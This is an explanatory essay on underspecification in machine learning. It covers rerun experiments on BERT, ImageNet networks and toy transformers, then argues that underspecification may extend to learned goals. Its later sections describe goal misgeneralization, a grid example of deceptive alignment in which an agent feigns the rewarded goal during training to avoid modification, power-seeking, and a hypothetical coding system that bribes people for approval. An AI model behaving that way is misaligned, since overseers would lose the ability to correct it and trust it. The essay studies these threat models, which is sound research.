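# Underspecification as a Threat Model for Learned Values and Goals

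## What underspecification is and how it was found in syntax and vision

A procedure for training machine-learning systems is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on new kinds of input. Researchers first documented this in systems that judge the logic of sentences and systems that classify photographs. Drawing on that finding, AI safety researchers have since asked whether the same holds for the values and goals that AI systems acquire in training. Two training runs that look equally good could yield one system that pursues what its designers intended and another that pursues something else. If so, underspecification would be a threat model, meaning a step-by-step account of how harm could occur that is precise enough to test. Some researchers hold that the problem does extend to goals. Others reply that training favours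 the intended goal, or that the earliest and longest stage of training decides the outcome and that developers can steer it.

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, the developer supplies examples, such as labelled photographs. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Because a network can memorise its training examples, the developer sets other examples aside beforehand and tests the trained network on those. Its score on them is called its held-out performance. Held-out examples come from the same source, or distribution, as the training examples, so a developer can expect a network that scores well to do well on more examples from that source. A good score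 doesn't guarantee good performance on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input that the training data did not contain.

Training is partly random because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A single number, the random seed, determines both. A developer who changes only the seed repeats the training with the same data, network design and settings, but with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Developers train large systems in stages, first pretraining them on a large body of general data and then fine-tuning them on examples of the wanted behaviour. Each stage has its own seed.

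Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one rule (philosophers call this underdetermination), so something besides the data must determine which rule a network learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

### The definition, and a case small enough to do by hand

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines underspecification as a property of a training procedure, which chooses a model from a given class. Each model f in the class has an expected loss R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the loss ℓ averaged over inputs X and correct answers Y from the training distribution. The procedure is underspecified if it could return any of many models whose expected loss is about as low as the class allows.

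The near-optimal set can be harmless, since two networks with different weights may give the same answers everywhere. It becomes a problem when its members generalize differently to other distributions, because a procedure that selects on held-out performance alone cannot distinguish them. Even if the set contains a model that would behave well in use, the procedure may return a different one.

A taxi company wants to predict fares, and the true price is 2 euros per kilometre. It has two measurements of each trip's distance, one from the odometer (x₁) and one from satellite (x₂), and it fits the model fare = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two measurements agree on every recorded trip, including those held out for testing, so the predicted fare is (w₁ + w₂) times the distance. Any two weights that add up to 2 therefore fit all the records without error. Then a taxi drives 3 kilometres, mostly through a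 tunnel, and the satellite registers only 1. The correct fare is 6 euros.

| w₁ (odometer) | w₂ (satellite) | Fare for an ordinary 5 km trip | Fare for the tunnel trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 10 | 12 |

The starting weights determine which row the company gets. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Here the two features are equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. If the weights start at (1, −1), training ends at (2, 0) and the tunnel fare is right. If they start at (−0.5, 0.5), training ends at (0.5, 1.5) and the tunnel fare is 3 euros. More training on ordinary trips would change nothing, since the error on them is already zero.

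If the company always starts both weights at zero, it gets (1, 1) and a 4-euro tunnel fare every time. Its choice of starting point settles the result, though it may well conclude that the data did.

D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial case from epidemiology. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D individually. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. But the first has about 30 percent of the population infected at its peak, while the second has under 5 percent. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and they show that the starting value of D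 in the fitting procedure determines the forecast. Working epidemiologists avoid this problem by using information other than case counts, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

### When every rerun errs alike

Models also fail in new surroundings for an older and more familiar reason, which is that the best fit to the training data is itself wrong. Suppose the taxi company's records did include tunnel trips, and the company had billed them by satellite. Only (0, 2) would then fit the data, so every rerun would find it and undercharge in tunnels. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the surgeon's judgment, which may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model of the training data has to use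 them. But the marks would be missing in a clinic where the network is supposed to help make that judgment.

To fix a structural failure, a developer must accept a worse score on held-out data, because the wanted behaviour conflicts with getting the best score. With an underspecified failure, the near-optimal set already contains a well-behaved model, and an added requirement can select it with little or no loss in score. D'Amour and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence of this from hospital records. Their models for predicting kidney injury relied on the time of day at which staff ordered tests, to a degree that varied with the seed. A model that never saw the timestamps predicted just as well on held-out patients.

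Experiments can distinguish the two kinds of failure. If a mismatch between training and use were the only cause, identically trained models should show the same defects. To test this, an experimenter repeats the training with only the seed changed, confirms that the reruns perform about equally well on held-out data, and then gives them a stress test, an evaluation designed to reveal differences that held-out performance does not. A wide spread in stress-test scores is evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues set three further criteria. The spread should be large compared with the spread on held-out data. Held-out scores should not predict stress-test scores, since otherwise the reruns were not really equal. The spread should also reflect systematic differences between the models, beyond what a small test would produce by chance.

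The rerun test can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out. For example, the company that always starts from zero would see no spread at all. Changing the seed samples only a small part of the near-optimal set and leaves every other arbitrary choice in place, from the optimization algorithm to the scheme for drawing the starting weights, so D'Amour and colleagues describe their protocol as conservative.

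### One hundred reruns of one language model

The best-known rerun experiment predates the definition by a year. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT one hundred times on MNLI, a standard collection of examples for natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. All hundred runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

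The models were close to interchangeable on held-out MNLI examples. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models picked at random agreed on 93.1 percent of the labels. Of the 9,815 examples, all hundred models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

In MNLI, sentences that share most of their words tend to entail each other, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring who did what to whom. The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are identical. The hundred models differed widely on HANS in ways that their held-out scores did not reveal. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, with a mean of 19 percent, on pairs that swapped subject and object, and from 4 to 76 percent on pairs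 where the confusion came from a prepositional phrase.

Guessing would earn 50 percent on HANS, and even the best rerun did only modestly better than that on the swaps, so the reruns should not be divided into those that learned syntax and those that did not. The variation was also mostly in one of the test's six categories. All the models did very well where the shortcuts happen to give correct answers. They all did badly in two other categories, which target related shortcuts, with averages of 5 and 13 percent. On passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers"), no rerun scored above 4 percent. The same hundred models therefore varied in how badly they failed on some kinds of sentences but hardly varied on others. The consistent failures might be structural, or they might reflect a bias that every rerun inherited from the one set of pretrained weights. Rerunning only the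 fine-tuning stage cannot distinguish between these explanations.

McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the loss. If the loss is the height of a landscape and the weights are a position in it, training moves downhill, and the landscape probably has many valleys of about the same depth. Small accidents determine which valley a model ends up in. Later work gives this explanation some support. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues grouped the hundred models by whether a low-loss path connects them. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), this produced essentially the same groups as sorting the models by their HANS scores, with the models that used syntax in one valley and those that relied on shared words in another. To reduce the variation, McCoy and colleagues suggest that developers could build in a stronger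 inductive bias, or choose training data that cover more kinds of sentence, which would make the valleys where models ignore syntax shallower.

### The same pattern in images, medicine and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same test to vision. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet-50 is a standard network for sorting them into categories. They trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. For comparison, they fine-tuned Big Transfer, a larger network already trained on some 300 million images, thirty times with different seeds and different ways of drawing the starting weights. They stress-tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the held-out ImageNet photographs, here at the most severe level, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean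 accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across reruns in parentheses.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 reruns) | Big Transfer (30 reruns) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

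The accuracy of the fifty ResNets had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on clean photographs did not predict its accuracy on damaged ones, and its accuracy under one kind of damage did not predict its accuracy under another, so no seed was better in general. The larger network, which was trained on more data, was much more accurate throughout. Its accuracy varied less between reruns than the ResNets' did on pixelated images, but more when the contrast changed.

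Their medical case is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times and tested the results on pictures from a type of camera that the training data had not included. The spread in accuracy was larger there than on the ordinary test set. Two of the reruns, whose stated confidence matched their actual accuracy almost identically on the four familiar cameras, came apart on the fifth. A hospital that bought one of the ten would have had no way of knowing which it had got. (Ten reruns and 287 photographs from the new camera is not a lot of evidence, though the difference in spread passed a significance test.)

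The researchers also tested language models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer either to someone with a stated occupation or to another person, and the grammar settled which. A model might still rely on the stereotype and link "she" to the nurse. They pretrained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version twenty times. All hundred models resolved ordinary pronouns with 96.0 to 96.5 percent accuracy, but the correlation between a model's gender leanings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research comparing different types of system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so random differences in training alone produced about as much variation as a change of design. Accuracy had almost no relation to stereotyping (a rank correlation of 0.08), so models could do well without the stereotype, but nothing in the training stopped them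 from using it.

The hundred pronoun models clustered according to which of the five pretrainings they came from. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the five versions on MNLI and repeated the HANS test, the MNLI models clustered the same way, though less sharply. The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed both affected the results. McCoy and colleagues had conjectured that their models would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too.

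The pattern persists in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026) is a study of language models that take speech as input. In it, six reruns at one training size differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The rerun with the best held-out score was the worst of the six on Common Voice. All six started from the same weights, so the whole difference came from the order of the data and from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

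### How much of the variation is real

Differences between reruns are easy to overrate. A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good models will score differently on it by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between reruns comes from this luck. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. The highest and lowest scores on the test set differed by 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

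The reason is that the networks' errors were nearly independent of one another. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one test photograph correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If those results were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83 percent. Independent errors average out over a large enough test. Jordan therefore estimated the variance in true accuracy by taking the variance in test scores across reruns, subtracting the variance that independent errors would produce, and rescaling the result slightly. For fully trained networks, the standard deviation of true accuracy was about 0.03 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it makes practically no difference on the training distribution which rerun a developer picks.

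Jordan's result removes the ordinary scatter of benchmark scores as evidence that could have been offered for underspecification. It is still consistent with underspecification, because the definition requires reruns to be equal on held-out data, and Jordan shows that they are even closer to equal than their scores suggest. Reruns differ more when the test data shift. Over a thousand ResNets trained on ImageNet, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the usual held-out set and 0.071 on a newly collected set meant to resemble it. On three deliberately different sets it was between 0.179 and 0.257 points, and it was highest on sketches of the same objects. Jordan reports the pattern as unexplained. The other exception to the near-equality of reruns was fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, a notoriously unstable procedure in which some reruns really are worse than others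 even on held-out data.

A quarter of a percentage point is small enough that, among fifty reruns, one would expect only one pair to differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches. On the pixelated images, D'Amour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors could produce at most 0.2 points, given the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's held-out set and an accuracy of about 20 percent. The 66-point spread on HANS is even harder to explain by sampling error. The weaker results deserve more suspicion. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten reruns of a skin-disease classifier on patients grouped by skin type. When they shuffled the patients at random, they found that most of the apparent variation could be noise. Only one skin type stood out, and they call that result exploratory. How much underspecification one finds depends heavily on the stress test, and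 a small test can make noise look like underspecification.

### Differences that pretraining leaves behind

McCoy and colleagues kept the pretraining fixed and varied the fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did the opposite on a much larger scale. Pretraining a real language model hundreds of times would be very expensive, so they built a miniature world of 5,175 cities. Their models, small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), were trained only on statements of geometric fact, such as the distance between one code-named city and another. The models weren't given the cities' locations, so to predict the statements well, a model has to learn something like a map.

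They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. Then they fine-tuned each one on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connected two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from the two regions, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

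The final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models passed the mixed test by scoring above 0.205, a threshold that Yang and Park set just above the best score of models whose pretraining never related the two regions. Only three reached 0.40. On held-out questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, the median model scored 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed.

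The models' losses were within 5 percent of each other but not equal, and models with lower loss did tend to generalize better (a correlation of −0.41, which accounts for about a sixth of the variance). To control for this, Yang and Park took 266 of the runs and fine-tuned each from the point in training where its held-out loss matched the others' to within about half a percentage point. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Choosing by loss would not have helped a developer much either, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the fifteen best generalizers.

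The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. Seven pretrained models, each fine-tuned with fourteen seeds, mostly kept their rank, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9 percent of the variance in the results. That figure is probably too high, because the seven models spanned the range from best to worst. A replication on 43 randomly chosen models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, gave a better estimate of 73.6 percent.

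This seems to conflict with the result from McCoy and colleagues, who got a range of 66 points by varying only the fine-tuning seed, but both results can be right. In the city experiment, the best and worst pretrained models were stable under fine-tuning, but those in between were not. One of them scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed. BERT's grasp of subject and object may have been similarly borderline. This is a guess, but it fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that both pretraining and fine-tuning contribute.

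Yang and Park also traced the cause to the map. When they supplied the cities' true coordinates to a model throughout training, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Scrambled coordinates had no effect. They then trained two poor models to reproduce the internal states of a good one, and accuracy rose from floor level to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to reproduce the good model's outputs did not improve their accuracy, even though their predictions moved closer to the good model's. Models that respond almost identically on the pretraining data can therefore differ internally, and that difference determines how they generalize after the next stage of training.

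All this comes from a toy world, as Yang and Park acknowledge, and the evidence on whether model size makes the problem better or worse is thin and mixed. Pythia is a family of small open language models, with ten pretraining reruns available at several sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of such reruns in models of 14 million to 410 million weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reruns' predictions became more similar early on, while the models were learning little more than how common each word is. They diverged as the models began to use context, even though all the models were improving. Reruns of the larger models then slowly converged again, but those of the smallest never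 did. For rare words, the predictions ended up further apart than they had been before training began.

So larger models agree more, at least on text like their training text. But when Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia reruns on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of those facts, accuracy varied more among the larger models. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Ten reruns at each of two sizes don't establish a trend, and both sizes are much smaller than the systems in use in 2026. Still, the comparison shows why growing agreement on familiar text is poor evidence of agreement elsewhere.

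None of these experiments measured a value, which for this threat model means a stable tendency to choose one kind of outcome over another across many situations. In nearly all of them, the stress test had a correct answer, and a rerun that did poorly lacked a skill, such as parsing the sentence, recognising the blurred dog or placing two cities on one map. The pronoun experiment comes closest to measuring a value, since a stereotype is a leaning rather than an inability, but it too concerned how a model interprets a sentence. A system could have every relevant skill in a new situation and use those skills for the wrong end, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Accuracy on a stress test for skills would not reveal this failure. Rerunning the training could, if the experimenter measures what the reruns choose. Later researchers have done this with reward models, which learn from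 human comparisons to score a language model's answers.

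## The case that the problem extends to goals

In reinforcement learning, designers give a system a numerical reward for what it does, and the training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers have long trained game-playing agents this way, and developers now train language models this way too. The designers choose the reward with an intended goal in mind. A proxy goal is another goal that would have earned the same reward in training. Researchers who think that underspecification extends to goals argue roughly as follows:

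1. Training changes a system according to how it behaves, whatever goal lies behind the behaviour.
2. In a limited range of training situations, several goals lead to the same behaviour.
3. Neither the training score nor the held-out score distinguishes those goals.
4. A capable system will at some point meet situations in which the goals require different actions.
5. If it has a proxy goal, it will then pursue that goal competently, because its skills still work.

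So a system can pass every ordinary test and later competently do something nobody wanted. The premises don't establish how often training produces a proxy goal.

The argument applies even when the reward is correct. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up, and it learns to empty the bin and start again, they have rewarded the wrong thing, which researchers call misspecification. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the system learns the wrong goal even though all the feedback in training was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore lists it as a way people could lose control of AI systems even after specifying their goals perfectly, since a system with the wrong goal may behave well in both training and safety testing.

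### Training selects behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made the argument about networks that are themselves optimizers. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it is one. A training algorithm is one too, since it searches for good weights. If it finds a network that plans, there are two objectives: the base objective, which the training algorithm uses, and the mesa-objective, which the network uses. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between them in two lines:

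θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. According to the lower line, the network follows whichever policy does best on its own objective. According to the upper line, the training algorithm chooses the weights whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the policy. If two mesa-objectives lead to the same policy in every training situation, they get the same score. (Developers do sometimes select on a network's internals, for instance by penalising large weights, but only very coarsely.)

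Suppose an agent is trained to find the door in a maze, and every door it sees in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, the two goals lead to different places.

The maze data, like the taxi company's records, contain nothing that could settle the matter. Hubinger and colleagues add a case in which the data contain the answer but training still can't use it. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An observer could work out that the lamp is what counts, because the reward comes with the light. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward.

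Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour a proxy. One is that more unintended goals than intended ones fit the training data, a counting argument that critics dispute. Another is that a proxy can take less computation. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes more computation than just trying to avoid pain. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and describe their work as "still only speculative". They thought that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous optimizers of this kind.

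### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A developer could avoid the problem by using a system only in situations like those in training. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because people want advanced systems largely for new problems. Some differences from training are also hard to remove. A system that runs longer than it did in training, or accumulates more memories, is in a new situation.

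In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about features of the world that happen not to change during training. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she tended to meet her friends in restaurants. It could have learned either to book what Alice prefers or to book restaurants. Once the pandemic starts and she asks for a video call, an assistant with the second goal might try to persuade her to go out instead. Developers can't list all such features beforehand, let alone vary them all during training.

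Shah and colleagues drop the assumption that the network contains an explicit objective, and define goals by behaviour. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in a new setting:

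- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model that simply breaks down does not meet this definition.

Their main example comes from earlier research at DeepMind, where nobody had designed the agent to fail. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world of obstacles and coloured spheres. It gains reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes at random between episodes, and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it is sometimes joined by a bot that visits the spheres in the right order, and it learns to follow the bot. The designers never rewarded the following itself, though the agent did have to predict the bot's position as a side task in training.

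For the test, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing reward, and ended up with far less than random movement would have earned. It still navigated the obstacles well, and it could observe its losses throughout. In another test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place. This was a failure of skill, and it lost the agent much less reward because standing still loses none.

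In a simpler game from the same paper, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters that chase it. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes were tested for 200 steps. They often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterwards, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The short-episode agents still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended goal and the pure proxy. Proxy goals can evidently come in degrees, which is hard to see when an agent must choose between doors and red objects.

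Shah and colleagues also found a case in a language model, DeepMind's Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model first asks the user for the missing values. Gopher did well on problems with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering, although it had been told to answer once all the values were known.

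These examples show that the failure can happen. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence about how often it happens, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it.

### Why goals may be worse placed than skills

Skills often carry over to new situations. Proponents of the argument think goals are less likely to, because a system has reason to correct mistakes that hinder its goal but not a mistake in the goal itself. Suppose a delivery robot wrongly believes a bridge is open. The mistake will delay it whatever its goal is, so if it is at all capable, it will correct its map when it reaches the barrier. Now suppose the map is right, but the robot has learned to collect signatures rather than to get parcels to the people who ordered them. In training the two always went together. If the robot then finds a neighbour who will sign for anything, its plan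 works perfectly, and nothing that happens gives it a reason to change its goal. Only the customers could tell that something is wrong, and the robot's goal gives it no reason to respond to them.

Capabilities and goals also differ in how easily training instils them. Accurate prediction and good planning help with almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment tends to make a system more capable. But feedback supports a particular human purpose only if someone has designed it to do so.

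*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) illustrates the difference between failures of skill and goal misgeneralization with an agent that has two learned parts. One predicts the outcome of each action, and the other predicts how much reward a given state will bring. The agent makes plans with the first and evaluates them with the second. Better predictions of outcomes should reduce failures of skill, but if the reward predictor is biased, they also make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes. General progress in capability could therefore make goal misgeneralization worse.

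Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding what its designers want would not make an advanced system adopt their goal. They accept that it may have this understanding, as a common reply says it will. In their account, the training algorithm determines a system's goals through its selection for low loss and its inductive biases, and these biases may favour simple goals over the ones people want. A system that already has some other goal can use its understanding of human wishes to pursue that goal.

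The asymmetry is plausible and gives a reason to expect a wrong goal to persist, but it is little evidence that training will produce one, which its proponents sometimes also need to show. It also weakens while correct feedback continues. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to cut down trees in a small world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning throughout. As it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover. Continued feedback can therefore correct a goal, provided that the damage is reversible.

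The spheres agent complicates the asymmetry. One could say that it had the right goal all along but falsely believed that its partner knew the way. On that reading, each penalty for a wrong sphere was evidence against that belief, and the agent failed to correct it. The advantage of skills over goals therefore depends on a system's ability to learn from its mistakes after training, which this agent lacked and more capable systems may have.

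### The step from classifiers to agents

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) applied D'Amour and colleagues' result to systems that act only by producing text. They list underspecification among the reasons such systems might behave badly outside their training distribution. Their example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which gave an earnest answer to the question "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" Putting examples of suitable replies in the prompt helped with this and some other nonsense questions, but not reliably. Because the example concerns a single model's failure to recognise nonsense, it does not show that equally good models can behave differently or have different goals. Kenton and colleagues also discuss Hubinger and colleagues' argument about goals, but they offer no experiment connecting it to underspecification.

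Shah and colleagues describe the feedback behind goal misgeneralization as underspecified rather than incorrect, since several goals are consistent with it. They treat goal misgeneralization as a special case of the broader problem that D'Amour and colleagues documented. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude from the broader problem that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely used general systems.

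Extending the problem to goals relies on an analogy. A hundred versions of BERT that handle subjects and objects differently are not agents with different aims. The argument from equal scores still applies, because it covers anything a developer selects by its score. Whether trained systems differ in their goals is a factual question, and there are several reasons they might not.

The systems may not have goals in the required sense. Ngo and colleagues say that a system plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to bring about the outcomes it favours. They find some evidence of this in game-playing and navigating agents, but they call its extent in existing systems an important open question. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining goals through behaviour.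 A "goal" in their sense may therefore be only a convenient description of what a system did in one setting, and it may not fit what the system does in the next.

Training might also constrain goals more tightly than it constrains rules of syntax. A rule about swapped subjects and objects matters only for the few sentences where word order decides the answer, whereas a goal influences nearly everything an agent does, so training would seem to have many more chances to correct a wrong goal. Proponents can answer that training can correct a wrong goal only in situations where it leads to different actions than the intended one, and that the mazes with red doors provide no such situations, however many the agent solves.

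This part of the literature lacks evidence from reruns. In the monster game, the agents that behaved differently had trained on episodes of different lengths, so they did not come from the same procedure with different seeds. The five premises don't strictly require reruns to differ. If every rerun learned to follow its partner, the inductive bias would have led to the proxy each time, just as the taxi company that always starts its weights at zero gets the same wrong fare. But the more specific claim, that two equally good runs of one procedure could yield systems with different values, requires evidence from reruns.

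### From different to dangerous

Two systems can have different goals without either being a threat. For example, one assistant may prefer short answers and another long ones, and the difference may only annoy some users. To argue that a difference in goals could lead to catastrophe, proponents need further premises about the nature of the goals and the system's capabilities.

Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical future systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model does its task as its designers meant it to. The deceptive model has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves well as long as it expects that penalty. The two act identically in training, even though the feedback is entirely correct. A few blue doors would have separated the goals in the maze, but adding a training situation would not separate these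 two models if the deceptive one expects a penalty for misbehaving in it. Shah and colleagues note that inductive biases will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other, and that their account does not predict which.

A toy example by Hubinger and colleagues shows why an agent might behave this way. On a grid of nine squares, the designers reward an agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five rounds, and the designers can modify it only after each of the first two, the training rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this does better by going to A until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three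 conditions for it: the system's goal must extend beyond the present round of training, it must have some model of what the training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

Ngo and colleagues also expect capable systems to learn broad goals that apply over long periods and in unfamiliar circumstances. Having more resources and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any such goal, so a system could seek power and come into conflict with people without having any hostile aim. In support, they cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021), which shows that the best policy for a randomly drawn reward function tends to lead to states from which many other goals would also be achievable. The theorem covers optimal policies, and later work extends it to some weaker ones, so how far it applies to trained networks depends on how closely they resemble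 such policies.

They also describe how training could reinforce goals like these. Many real tasks require acquiring resources, so a system trained on a wide range of them might come to want resources for their own sake, even if every reward was correct. This would be underspecification that persists despite diverse training. Only part of their case depends on underspecification, though. They also expect systems to learn bad goals from human raters who reward convincing falsehoods, and from opportunities to tamper with the reward. Evidence that training determines goals well when feedback is correct would not address the problem of mistaken raters.

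Shah and colleagues tell a story in which most of these premises hold. Programmers train a system to write software, clicking a "merge" button to approve its good contributions. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the button, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later, when it understands its situation better and is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into financial systems and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

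Goal misgeneralization has since entered the mainstream literature on AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists it alongside misspecified goals as one of two ways a system can become misaligned. Its example is an agent that ran to the place where a coin had always been and ignored the coin. According to the report, a loss of control would require a misaligned system that can undermine human oversight, and people would have to deploy it with enough access and permissions to do serious damage. The report lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as a key gap in the evidence.

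## What behaviour can and cannot establish about a goal

The argument about goals depends on the premise that different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Philosophers knew a general form of this problem long before modern machine learning, and mathematicians have since worked out how much behaviour reveals about a goal under various assumptions.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before some chosen future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

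Saul Kripke raised a related problem about rules in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and you now answer 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that *Meaning and Rule-Following* gives in Kripke's notation:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

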